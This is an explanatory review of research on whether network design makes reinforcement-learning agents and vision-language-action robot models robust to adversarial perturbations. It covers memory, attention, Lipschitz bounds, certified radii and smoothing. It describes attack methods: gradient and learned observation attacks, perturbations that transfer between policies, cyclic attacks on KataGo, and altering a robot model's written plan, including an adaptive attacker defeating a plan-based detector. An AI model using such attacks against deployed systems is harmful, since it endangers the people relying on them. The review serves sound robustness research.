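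In image classifiers, by contrast, adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training data, usually works better with larger networks. The network has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each example, which can require a more complicated boundary between categories than separating the examples alone. Corsi and colleagues used ordinary training, which does little to correct a network's behaviour in situations it rarely meets. Extra capacity could therefore reduce robustness under ordinary training but increase it under adversarial training. Researchers could test this in policies by training networks of several sizes with both methods, then training new attackers against each network.

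Corsi and colleagues also compared activation functions in networks of the same size and found no consistent effect. Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU, had the lowest adversarial rate in Jumping World (0.02%) and the highest in navigation (2.84%). Tanh, an S-shaped function, had the highest rate in Jumping World and the lowest in navigation. Bai and colleagues gained nine points by putting GELU into an image classifier, but they used adversarial training, so the two findings don't conflict.

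### Memory

A policy with memory can compare its current observation with earlier ones. If it estimates its position by averaging ten readings, an attacker who shifts one reading by ε moves the estimate by only ε/10. But an attacker who shifts all ten by ε in the same direction moves the estimate by the full ε. The attackers in these experiments can alter every observation, so averaging alone would help little.

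Checking observations for consistency is more promising. An agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can rule out some false observations of its current position. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues calculated a policy with an eight-state memory, and it earned an almost perfect reward against the attacker that had defeated the memoryless policy. However, they designed this policy against that attacker, and one that adapted to the memory might do better. Memory may also help an attacker, because a false observation can influence later actions too.

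To test how memory affects robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots. The feedforward policies had two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory. The recurrent policies had a 64-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer that learns what to keep in its hidden state and what to discard. Each kind of network received either ordinary training or adversarial training, in which the policy and a learned attacker took turns to improve. The table gives each policy's average reward under the most damaging attack.

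| Robot | Feedforward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feedforward, adversarial training | LSTM, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

With ordinary training, an LSTM's memory helped a little on three robots and hurt on the fourth. With adversarial training, the LSTM did better than the feedforward network on all four, although its small lead on HalfCheetah could be due to chance. Adversarial training helped more than memory on every robot. It raised the feedforward policies' rewards under attack by 340 to 2,830 points, and replacing the feedforward network with an LSTM then added 248 to 1,006.

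Some of the LSTM's lead may have nothing to do with resisting attacks. After adversarial training, it also earned 349 to 928 points more than the feedforward network when nobody attacked, and on every robot except Walker2d, this lead was larger than its lead under attack. The LSTM may have learned the task better while an attacker was interfering with its training. It was also larger. By a rough count, it had 34,000 parameters in Hopper, compared with 5,000 for the feedforward network. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of memory from the effects of size and ordinary performance.

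The attacks were adaptive and unusually thorough. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each policy in the table and reported the most damaging result. They gave the attackers an LSTM when the victim had one, because a recurrent victim's response depends on its earlier observations. To limit the effect of chance, they trained 21 policies for each combination of network and training method and chose the one with median robustness.

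Even so, the learned attackers may have been further from optimal against recurrent policies than against feedforward ones. An optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as any other method. But an older attack, based on estimates of each action's long-term value, did more damage than the learned attackers against four of the study's twelve recurrent policies, compared with only one of its sixteen feedforward policies. The recurrent policies' true worst case may therefore be further below the reported figures than the feedforward policies' is.

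The best results came from adding a third ingredient, a training penalty on policies whose actions change a lot when their observations change a little. With this penalty, the adversarially trained LSTM's reward under attack rose from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues did not report a feedforward network that combined the penalty with adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of this result depends on memory. A feedforward network with the penalty alone scored 2,511 on Ant, well above the LSTM that had only adversarial training. (*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) pursues the same aim by limiting sensitivity through the network's design.)

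### Attention modules in convolutional policies

An attack on a game screen usually changes the whole image, although only a few parts of it matter for the next move. A network that ignored the other parts might avoid much of the perturbation. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by adding a bottleneck attention module to a small CNN that plays Atari games. The module calculates which areas of the image and which of the network's channels are most relevant to the task, rather than comparing pairs of tokens as a transformer layer does.

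They also added a "recovery" step that runs only after training. It multiplies the activations entering the module by the module's output, so activations from areas that the module marks as unimportant shrink towards zero. The table gives average scores over ten games in which the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
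|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.4 | 504 | 29.5 |
| CNN with attention | 0.5 | 70 | 33 |
| CNN, adversarial training | 0.2 | 297 | 166.5 |
| CNN with attention, adversarial training | 1.5 | 253 | 42 |
| The same, with the recovery step | 6.3 | 687 | 170 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the attention module well, because the module adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters. The module made almost no difference in Breakout and Space Invaders, and the score in Ms. Pac-Man was much lower with it. After adversarial training, the network with attention did better than the plain CNN only in Breakout. So attention alone did not make these policies more robust.

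The recovery step raised the network's score under attack in all three games, about fourfold in Breakout and Space Invaders and nearly threefold in Ms. Pac-Man. In Space Invaders, though, the improved score only about matched that of the plain CNN with adversarial training. The policies were also still very vulnerable. In Breakout, the network with the recovery step scored 6.3 under attack, less than a tenth of the 97 it scored without one.

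These gains may also disappear against an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the network but not that the defender would add a recovery step. Bykovets and colleagues say researchers should next test an attacker with full knowledge. This attacker could calculate gradients through the multiplication and concentrate its changes in the areas the module keeps. It could also try to change the attention map, much as adversarial patches draw a vision transformer's attention to themselves.

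### Decision Transformers

A Decision Transformer treats acting as predicting the next item in a sequence. According to *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), it learns from recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards and generates actions meant to reach a desired total reward. It combines attention with a memory of past events, but it also replaces the usual training objective. A difference in robustness between a Decision Transformer and an ordinary policy could therefore come from its architecture or its training objective.

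The training objective can also create a weakness. Suppose a policy must choose between two moves in a game. The risky move earns 10 points if the opponent replies badly and loses 10 if the opponent replies well, while the safe move always earns 3. In the recorded games used for training, most opponents replied badly. A Decision Transformer asked for 10 points will choose the risky move, because only that move earned 10 points in those games, and it will lose 10 points against a strong opponent.

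Labeling each recorded move with the result expected against a strong opponent can fix this without changing the network. The risky move then has a label of −10 and the safe move a label of 3, so the same transformer chooses the safe move when given the highest available value as its target.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies this idea to games that also involve chance. Its method, CART (Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer), treats each stage as a small game between the policy and an adversary. It calculates each move's value if both sides play at equilibrium, and the transformer conditions its actions on this value instead of on a desired total reward. The paper reports consistently better worst-case results across a range of artificial games.

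CART's gain over a standard Decision Transformer is evidence that the new training target helps. Both systems use transformers, so the comparison shows little about whether transformers are more robust than other networks. CART also defends against an opponent's moves, not the false observations used in the Atari and robot experiments. The paper describes the adversarial robustness of such sequence models as largely unexplored.

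Comparisons of performance without attacks also tend to change the network and the objective together. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes a comparison by Bhargava and colleagues, who found Decision Transformers preferable to two conventional methods when rewards were rare, the data were poor or tasks were long. The conventional methods used simple feedforward networks. To better isolate the transformer's effect, researchers could train a transformer and a feedforward or recurrent network on the same recorded data, with the same desired total rewards, and then train an attacker against each.

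### Perturbations that transfer between policies

If different architectures shared the same weaknesses, changing the network would offer little protection, even against an attacker who could not see the new one. Huang and colleagues found that attacks transferred between training runs of one architecture, but they did not show transfer between different architectures. Attacks that changed a few pixels by large amounts transferred especially well. Such attacks could, for example, draw a false ball on the Pong screen.

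Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, used a simpler kind of attack. She calculated a perturbation from a single frame and then added it unchanged to every frame of another episode, either of the same game or of a different one. She measured the damage as

impact = (clean score − score under attack) / (clean score − worst possible score),

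where the worst possible score comes from choosing the worst action at every step. An impact of 0 means no damage, and an impact of 1 means that the policy did as badly as possible. In Pong, a perturbation calculated in Pong itself had an impact of 1.0, and one calculated in a different game had an impact of about 0.95. Random noise of the same size had an impact of 0.045.

In the full version of the paper (2021), Korkmaz tested whether these perturbations transfer between network designs. She calculated a perturbation on a duelling network, which has separate branches for the value of the situation and the relative merit of each action, and applied it to four Pong policies, two with duelling networks and two without. The impact was 1.0 on all four. She concludes that policies learn the same fragile features regardless of architecture.

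The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The four policies differed in only one architectural feature, the duelling branches. Their only other difference was prioritised replay, a training method that affects which past experiences a policy learns from. Pong also seems too easy to attack for differences to show, since even perturbations calculated in another game had an impact of at least 0.966 on the four policies. A convincing test would include networks that process images differently, such as a CNN and a transformer, and games in which some attacks fail.

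Corsi and colleagues found that harmful inputs barely transferred between robot navigation policies, even those with the same architecture. They located harmful inputs for one policy and started four others near them. These four collided in 1% to 3% of runs, about their normal rate, but in 17% to 21% when they started near their own harmful inputs.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Korkmaz added the same perturbation to every image, whereas Corsi and colleagues placed agents in situations that one policy had misjudged and then let them act on true observations. A single perturbation can disrupt many policies even if those policies misjudge different situations when given true observations. The navigation policies also received only 17 numbers, while an Atari policy typically receives 28,224 pixel values, which gives an attacker many more ways to change the input slightly.

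Perturbations that transfer from a substitute policy usually do less damage than those an attacker could compute with access to the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Breakout policies trained with four algorithms. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method left the policies with about 31% to 33% of their normal scores when computed on a substitute policy, and about 8% to 10% when computed on the victim itself.

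Their own attack did more damage. It uses a transformer to choose each perturbation based on earlier observations, actions and perturbations. When the attack was designed on a substitute for the victim, it left the victims with about 5% to 8% of their normal scores. With direct access to the victims, it left them with 2% or less. The extra damage can't be attributed to the transformer alone, because the attack also uses a new method of estimating which perturbations will do the most harm later. He and colleagues grouped the victims by training algorithm, so their results don't show which network designs resist the attack best.

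## Can a network's design guarantee robustness?

A network's design can guarantee that a policy's action stays the same when an attacker slightly alters what the policy observes, whatever method the attacker uses. Memory and attention offer no such guarantee, so a stronger attack might still lower the rewards that researchers measured. The guarantee comes from a limit on how much the network's outputs can change when its input changes. In Pong, networks with such a limit withstood much larger attacks than an ordinary CNN, with almost no loss in normal play. But the guarantee often covers only tiny alterations, and it doesn't apply to an opponent who reaches strange positions through legal moves.

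### Lipschitz bounds

A network *f* has a Lipschitz bound γ if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*,

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)‖ ≤ γ · ‖*x* − *x′*‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a bound of 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. The smallest bound that holds is the network's Lipschitz constant.

The bounds of successive layers multiply. Suppose one layer has a bound of 3 and the next a bound of 2. A change of 0.1 in the input becomes a change of at most 0.3 after the first layer and at most 0.6 after the second, so together they have a bound of 6. The smallest bound for a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights stretch any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU have a bound of 1, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a bound for the whole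 network.

This product can be far higher than the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal movements and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every movement unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) points out that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so designers have to work with upper bounds.

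For a network trained in the usual way, the product is typically too large to be useful. The true sensitivity can also be high. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows an image on which an ordinary CNN scored the top category 10.2 higher than the next. Moving the image a distance of about 0.07 erased that lead. A network with a bound of 1 was guaranteed to keep its answer up to a distance of about 0.24.

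Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound. They multiply the contents of tokens by weights that depend on the same tokens, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the tokens' values grow. Designers can obtain a bound by scoring pairs of tokens by the distance between them, but this bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers can therefore prove stronger guarantees for convolutional networks than for transformers, though this doesn't show that transformers are easier to fool.

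### Building the bound into a layer

One way to keep a network's sensitivity low is to add a penalty to the training loss for weights that amplify their input. But training trades this penalty off against task performance, so the final weights may still exceed the intended limit.

Parameterisation avoids this problem. Training adjusts a free matrix P, and a formula turns P into the weights W that the layer uses. The formula gives a spectral norm of at most 1 for every possible P. The Cayley layer, for example, computes

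A = P − Pᵀ and W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Take a two-by-two P whose top-right entry is 0.5 larger than its bottom-left entry. W then has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rotate a vector by about 53 degrees without changing its length. Any other two-by-two P gives another rotation, so nothing that happens in training can break the bound. To give the whole network a bound of γ instead of 1, the designer multiplies its input and its output by √γ.

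Spectral normalisation, the best-known method, divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. The layer then can't amplify a signal in any direction, but it may shrink signals in most directions. If a useful signal shrinks by half in each of five layers, only about 3% of it reaches the output. The network's true sensitivity ends up far below its bound, and the network may be unable to respond strongly enough to play well.

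Barbara and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with three less conservative layers. The almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales the columns of its weight matrix, and training tends to bring its stretch factors close to 1. The Cayley layer's stretch factors all equal 1. The Sandwich layer places an activation function between two linear maps and bounds the three together. Its weight matrices can stretch their input by a factor of more than 1 as long as the whole combination does not, so it can represent more functions under the same bound.

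### The certified radius

Suppose a policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. Let *m* be the gap between the two highest scores. An attacker has to close this gap to change the action.

If the list of scores moves by a distance *d*, the gap between any two of them can shrink by at most √2 · *d*. The worst case lowers the top score by *d*/√2 and raises its rival by the same amount. An alteration of size ‖δ‖ moves the scores by at most γ‖δ‖, so it shrinks the gap by at most √2 · γ‖δ‖. The action therefore can't change while ‖δ‖ is less than

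*r* = *m* / (√2 · γ).

This is the certified radius. With a gap of 0.8 and a bound of 2, it is 0.8 / 2.828, or 0.283. Computing it takes a single run of the network. The policy doesn't need the true observation either, because if the radius around the altered observation is larger than the attacker's budget, the true observation must lead to the same action.

A radius of 0.283 is too small to cover a change of one brightness step in every pixel value an Atari policy receives. The input has 28,224 values (four frames of 84 by 84), and changing each by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, produces a change of Euclidean size √28,224 / 255 = 0.659. The guarantee covers changing every value by up to about 0.43 of a step, or changing one pixel by up to 72 steps. For the same bound to cover one step everywhere, the gap would have to be at least 1.86.

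Lowering the bound doesn't necessarily increase the radius. Halving every score halves both the bound and the gap, so the policy is exactly as robust as before. Training has to produce large gaps while the design holds the bound fixed. One way to train for large gaps is to penalise any gap smaller than √2 · γ times the desired radius.

### Pendulum swing-up and Pong

Barbara and colleagues tested bounded policies under attack but did not calculate certified radii. In their simpler task, a policy swings a pendulum upright and balances it by applying a torque between −1 and 1. The best policy switches sharply between directions, so a small error in the observed angle can reverse its action.

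An ordinary network earned an average reward of −153, and a network of Sandwich layers with a bound of 4 and a similar number of parameters earned −157. Barbara and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ordinary network and reused them for the bounded one, so the comparison doesn't favour the bounded design. They then attacked the observations with perturbations of size 0.11, optimised through the simulator to reduce reward over time. The ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but under the bounded policy it only wobbled slightly. The bound of 4 means that an attack of this size can change the bounded policy's torque by at most 0.44.

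The bounded policy also worked when observations arrived a tenth of a second late, a delay that made the ordinary policy fail. A late observation is off by however far the pendulum has since moved, and a less sensitive policy reacts less to that error. But with a bound of 3, the network performed worse even without an attack, probably because it could no longer switch direction sharply enough.

In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21, and a policy loses if its score falls below zero. Barbara and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that made each policy lose, averaging over four training runs and 20 games. They used random noise and two versions of PGD, one limiting the Euclidean size of the change and the other limiting the change to any pixel.

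| Network and bound | Score without attack | Random noise needed to win | Euclidean attack needed | Per-pixel attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN, none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, 10 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation, 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation, 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL, 100 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
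| Cayley, 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich, 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

With a bound of 10, the Sandwich policy withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as those that beat the CNN, and per-pixel attacks more than five times as large, but it scored 0.6 points lower in normal play. With a bound of 20, it was still much more robust than the CNN and scored no lower in normal play. The successful Euclidean attacks on it seemed to shift the opponent's paddle and hide the puck, which disguises the state of the game. They also seemed to target the white boundary walls, though it is less clear why the policy would be sensitive to those. Barbara and colleagues suspect that the network confuses the walls' straight lines with a paddle.

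Spectral normalisation did badly. It never produced a winning policy with a bound of 20 or less, and with a bound of 60 its policy was easier to beat than the CNN. The second result partly reflects the measure, because a policy that normally wins by one point can be beaten with only a small drop in score. The method also seems to leave much of its bound unused. When Barbara and colleagues searched for the most damaging inputs to networks with a bound of 10, the highest sensitivity they found was 2.8 with spectral normalisation, 6.9 for the Sandwich network and 9.0 for the Cayley network. The Sandwich policy played better than the Cayley policy and was more robust, even though it used less of its bound. This supports the view that the range of functions a layer can represent also matters.

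The sizes in the table appear to be on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, although the paper doesn't state the unit. If so, the best policy still loses when an attacker changes each pixel by about two brightness levels. Because Pong isn't differentiable, Barbara and colleagues' attack tried to change the policy's output as much as possible at each step instead of planning to reduce its score over the game. Zhang and colleagues' learned attackers do plan ahead, so they might beat the bounded policies with even smaller changes.

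### Limiting the effect of a change to every pixel

A bound on a perturbation's Euclidean size is better suited to attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount than to attacks that change every pixel slightly. SortRL, the method in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, instead limits how much any score can change when no pixel changes by more than ε.

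Each unit in the network's main layers adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes their absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then returns a weighted sum with the fixed weights 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on, which add up to no more than 1. If no input changes by more than ε, neither the sorted values nor their weighted sum can change by more than ε. Training changes only the offsets, so this bound always holds. In the worst case, the top score falls by ε and the second-highest score rises by ε, so the certified radius is half the gap between them, regardless of the number of pixels.

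Nie and colleagues, who developed SortRL, first trained an ordinary policy for each game, then trained the sorting network to copy its choices and widen the gap between scores. In four Atari games, between 99.7% and 100% of the resulting policies' actions were guaranteed not to change if an attacker altered every pixel by up to 1/255. An ordinary network trained with a loss based on computed output ranges came close, with 98% or more in three of the games and 89% in Pong. A guarantee against pixel changes this small therefore does not require a special architecture.

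Nie and colleagues give no certificates for larger changes, but they did test the policies with attacks. The table compares SortRL with the best result from ordinary networks trained on gradually stronger attacks.

| Game and largest change per pixel | Ordinary networks, gradual training | SortRL |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 10/255 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 21.2 | 27.2 |
| Bank Heist, 5/255 | 1,225.5 | 1,299.1 |
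| Bank Heist, 15/255 | 961.5 | 1,193.8 |
| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 42,490 | 39,924 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 25,325 | 32,433 |

A standard policy with no defence scored zero in all six cases. SortRL's advantage is clearest under the strongest attacks. That advantage may not come from the architecture alone, because SortRL also has its own training method, which Nie and colleagues didn't use to train an ordinary network. For video games, they also added two ordinary linear layers to make the networks more expressive. They relied on computed output ranges to keep those layers robust, so the sorting layers alone don't guarantee the bound in these networks.

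In Jumper, a game with computer-generated levels, SortRL scored 9.1 both without an attack and when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 40/255. The policy may be that robust, or the attack may have been too weak. Nie and colleagues used only PGD, a gradient-based attack, for this test. A sorting unit takes most of its value from one or two inputs, so the gradient may provide little information about the others. An attack that uses no gradients would help show which explanation is right.

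Later work on bounded policies has mostly added theory. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trains policies to imitate recorded behaviour under a Lipschitz limit and relates that limit to the reward they could lose under attack. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that removing weights from a policy network can't worsen one upper bound on its sensitivity. The paper notes that this bound can be loose, so improving it doesn't show that attacks have become less effective. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still lists certification in reinforcement learning as future work.

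### Smoothing any network with noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee without restricting the architecture. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the certified Euclidean radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Ψ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.128. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run to produce its certificate, while smoothing needs many, and its guarantee holds only with high probability because the sample of noisy copies might be unrepresentative.

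Noise can also make a policy much worse at its task. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.1 cut the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The researchers therefore deployed the policies without smoothing, so the certificates didn't apply to the policies in use. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward in normal conditions and little or no more under attack. It reports that training designed for smoothing improves both.

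Smoothing can also guarantee a minimum expected reward for a whole episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends earlier guarantees to account for how much the reward varies. The attacker has one budget to spread over all the steps. A budget with a Euclidean size of 0.5, divided equally over 100 steps, allows each perturbation a size of only 0.05. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees, especially with larger attack budgets, but too much caution made the guarantees worse.

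### Attacks outside the guarantee

No adaptive attack can change the action inside the certified radius, even if the attacker knows the weights, retrains or uses more computation. The derivation does not depend on how the attacker chooses the altered input. This guarantee is stronger than passing any number of tests, but it holds only if the bound is correct. Some spectral normalisation software underestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that classed a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though researchers found many successful attacks inside the supposed radius.

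The certificate does not protect against an attacker who can make changes larger than its radius. Turning a patch of ten by ten pixels from black to white is a change of Euclidean size 10, compared with the radius of 0.283 in the example. The certificate also guarantees only that the action is stable, so a policy that chooses a bad action from the true observation will choose the same bad action from every observation within the radius.

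Small gaps in coverage add up over an episode. If the certificate covers every state the policy visits, an attacker within the budget can't change any action, and the episode proceeds as if there were no attack. A single uncovered state voids this guarantee for the episode. At a budget of 1/255, SortRL's certificate covered 99.98% of actions in RoadRunner and 99.69% in Bank Heist. If uncovered states occurred independently, the chance of 1,000 covered actions in a row would be 82% in RoadRunner and less than 5% in Bank Heist. Nie and colleagues measured coverage in games without an attack, and it may be lower in the states that follow a wrong action.

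Errors can also build up inside a policy with memory. Suppose a recurrent network's hidden state can magnify an earlier error by a factor of up to 1.1 at each step. After 50 steps, the error could be about 117 times as large, so a small bound on error growth per step doesn't ensure a useful bound for the whole episode.

The guarantee doesn't protect against an opponent who wins through legal moves. When KataGo loses to a cyclic attack, its input shows every stone correctly, but it misjudges the position. Moving a single stone to complete a ring can greatly change KataGo's evaluation when it shouldn't. A Lipschitz bound strict enough to prevent this would make the network play badly, because a single stone often does decide whether a group lives or dies. The adversary can also keep playing until the board is far from any position that KataGo judges correctly, and a certificate there would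 only confirm that KataGo makes the same losing move on slightly altered boards.

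## Do robot policies differ in robustness by architecture?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. VLAs rely heavily on attention layers, for which researchers can prove only weak robustness guarantees, so the evidence about their robustness comes from attacks. VLAs with different architectures perform very differently in these tests. Random camera noise that barely affected two models made a third fail most of its tasks. But the models also differ in size, training and number of cameras, so the tests don't show that architecture is responsible. The model that looked most robust in 2025 failed almost completely in 2026, when researchers designed an attack for the way it produces movements.

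### From camera image to movement

A VLA has two essential stages and sometimes a third between them. A vision encoder converts each camera image into vectors, which a language model processes together with the instruction. Some models then carry out a reasoning step. Finally, an action head produces the movement. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) write this as

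*a* = *f*ₐ( *f*ᵣ( *f*ᵥ(*o*), ℓ ) ),

where *o* is the camera image, ℓ is the instruction, and *f*ᵥ, *f*ᵣ and *f*ₐ are the vision, reasoning and action stages. The output *a* is a list of seven numbers that tell the arm how to move and turn its hand and whether to close the gripper.

An attacker can interfere at any stage. Changing the image's pixels, or placing a printed patch in front of the camera, affects the vision encoder and everything after it. If the model writes a plan in words, the attacker can alter the plan before the action head uses it. The attacker can also disturb the commands sent to the motors, which bypasses the reasoning.

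A reasoning step could reduce the effect of an altered image, for example by working out from the instruction which object the robot should pick up. But it could also turn a small error in the image into a large error in the movement.

### Three models under attack

Trinh and colleagues compared three VLAs that differ in whether and how they reason. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning step and produces its action in a single pass. DeepThinkVLA writes a plan in words before acting. RD-VLA refines a hidden state, a set of numbers that people can't read as text, by passing it through the same layers 12 times.

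They tested the models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. Each success rate in the table comes from 600 attempts at 40 tasks, and each attack affects only one stage. Noise levels are standard deviations, and for images they appear to be on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (single pass) | DeepThinkVLA (written plan) | RD-VLA (hidden loop) |
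|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Image noise, 0.1 | 96.0% | 93.3% | 54.2% |
| Image noise, 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step gradient attack, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transferred) |
| Ten-step gradient attack, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step gradient attack, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise on the commands, 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Noise on the commands, 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

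RD-VLA is by far the least robust to altered images. The small gap between the other two under image noise could be due to chance, but they clearly differ under the ten-step attack. OpenVLA-OFT falls to 18.2%, even though the attack changes each pixel by less than a sixth of the noise's standard deviation.

An evaluator who used only the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, would rank OpenVLA-OFT and DeepThinkVLA in the wrong order. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls only from 83.8% to 78.8% as this attack's budget grows from 4/255 to 32/255, but ten smaller steps within the 4/255 budget reduce it to 35.2%. The first gradient evidently points in a poor direction, and the attack has to recalculate it along the way to find the most harmful changes.

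RD-VLA's one-step result isn't comparable with the others because Trinh and colleagues attacked it with perturbations designed on DeepThinkVLA. A direct attack would probably have done more damage. They attacked RD-VLA directly in the ten-step test, calculating gradients through all 12 passes of its loop.

Noise on the commands affects the three models about equally. All succeed in at least 76% of attempts at a noise level of 0.1 and in less than 9% at 0.5. This suggests that RD-VLA's particular weakness lies somewhere between the camera and the action, rather than in an inability to recover from a bad movement.

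Only DeepThinkVLA has a written plan to attack. Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in the plan with a random one from LIBERO's list of 29, which lowered success from 93.0% to 87.0%. The model usually handled the right object even when its plan named the wrong one, so it must get much of its information from the image and the instruction. A check that used the written plan to detect attacks while the robot was running stopped being useful once the attacker adapted to it.

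### Does a longer loop amplify errors more?

RD-VLA's loop suggests an obvious explanation for its weakness. If each pass magnifies an error slightly, 12 passes could magnify it a great deal. Trinh and colleagues tested this by measuring the amplification

ρ = ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ε,

where *a* is the normal action, *a*′ is the action under attack and ε is the size of the perturbation. Under image noise of 0.2, the amplification was 0.56 for OpenVLA-OFT, 1.84 for DeepThinkVLA and 4.61 for RD-VLA. RD-VLA's figure is about 8.2 times OpenVLA-OFT's.

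Suppose the loop accounts for this whole difference and each pass multiplies an error by the same factor L. Then L¹² = 8.22, so L is about 1.192. Going from 8 passes to 12 should multiply the amplification by 1.192⁴, or about 2.0.

Users can change the number of passes in RD-VLA without retraining it, so Trinh and colleagues ran it with 4, 8 and 12. Under the ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255, the amplification was almost the same each time, at 48.68, 48.70 and 48.96. They conclude that the weakness is built into the architecture and doesn't accumulate with each pass, and they think it probably comes from the vision encoder and the state on which the loop settles.

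The test is less decisive than it appears, because the attack may already have been doing as much damage as it could. With 12 passes, the average change in RD-VLA's action was 1.510 at a budget of 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255. Doubling the budget barely increased the change, so the calculated amplification fell from about 96 to 49. If the attack had already moved the action about as far as it could after 8 passes, 4 more would make no difference, even if the loop does magnify small errors.

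Trinh and colleagues noticed this levelling off and took it as further evidence that attacks push the loop into a state that no longer depends on the size of the attack. That may be right, but it doesn't show what happens under smaller perturbations. The prediction of 2.0 also came from random noise, while the test used an optimised attack. A better test would vary the number of passes under mild image noise. At a noise level of 0.05, for example, RD-VLA still succeeds in 73.8% of attempts, which leaves room for its performance to rise or fall.

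Shortening the loop is unlikely to be a useful defence. With 4 passes, RD-VLA's success rate without an attack fell to 72.8%, and the ten-step attack still reduced it to zero.

### Is architecture the cause?

The three models differ in size, action heads, fine-tuning procedures and data augmentation, as well as in reasoning. OpenVLA-OFT has about 7 billion parameters, DeepThinkVLA about 3 billion and RD-VLA 0.5 billion. Augmentation alone could matter a great deal, since Bai and colleagues found that it could more than double an image classifier's accuracy under a patch attack.

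Trinh and colleagues tried to rule out these other explanations. Their best comparison is between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which both use the Prismatic vision-language backbone. Image noise of 0.2 lowered RD-VLA's performance by about 74 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 7.5. Backbone family can't explain this gap, but model size might, since the two models differ 14-fold in size.

They argue against size as the explanation because robustness doesn't rise steadily with it. The middle-sized model did best under the ten-step attack. This shows that size isn't the only influence, but the smallest model was the least robust, and its size may be part of the reason.

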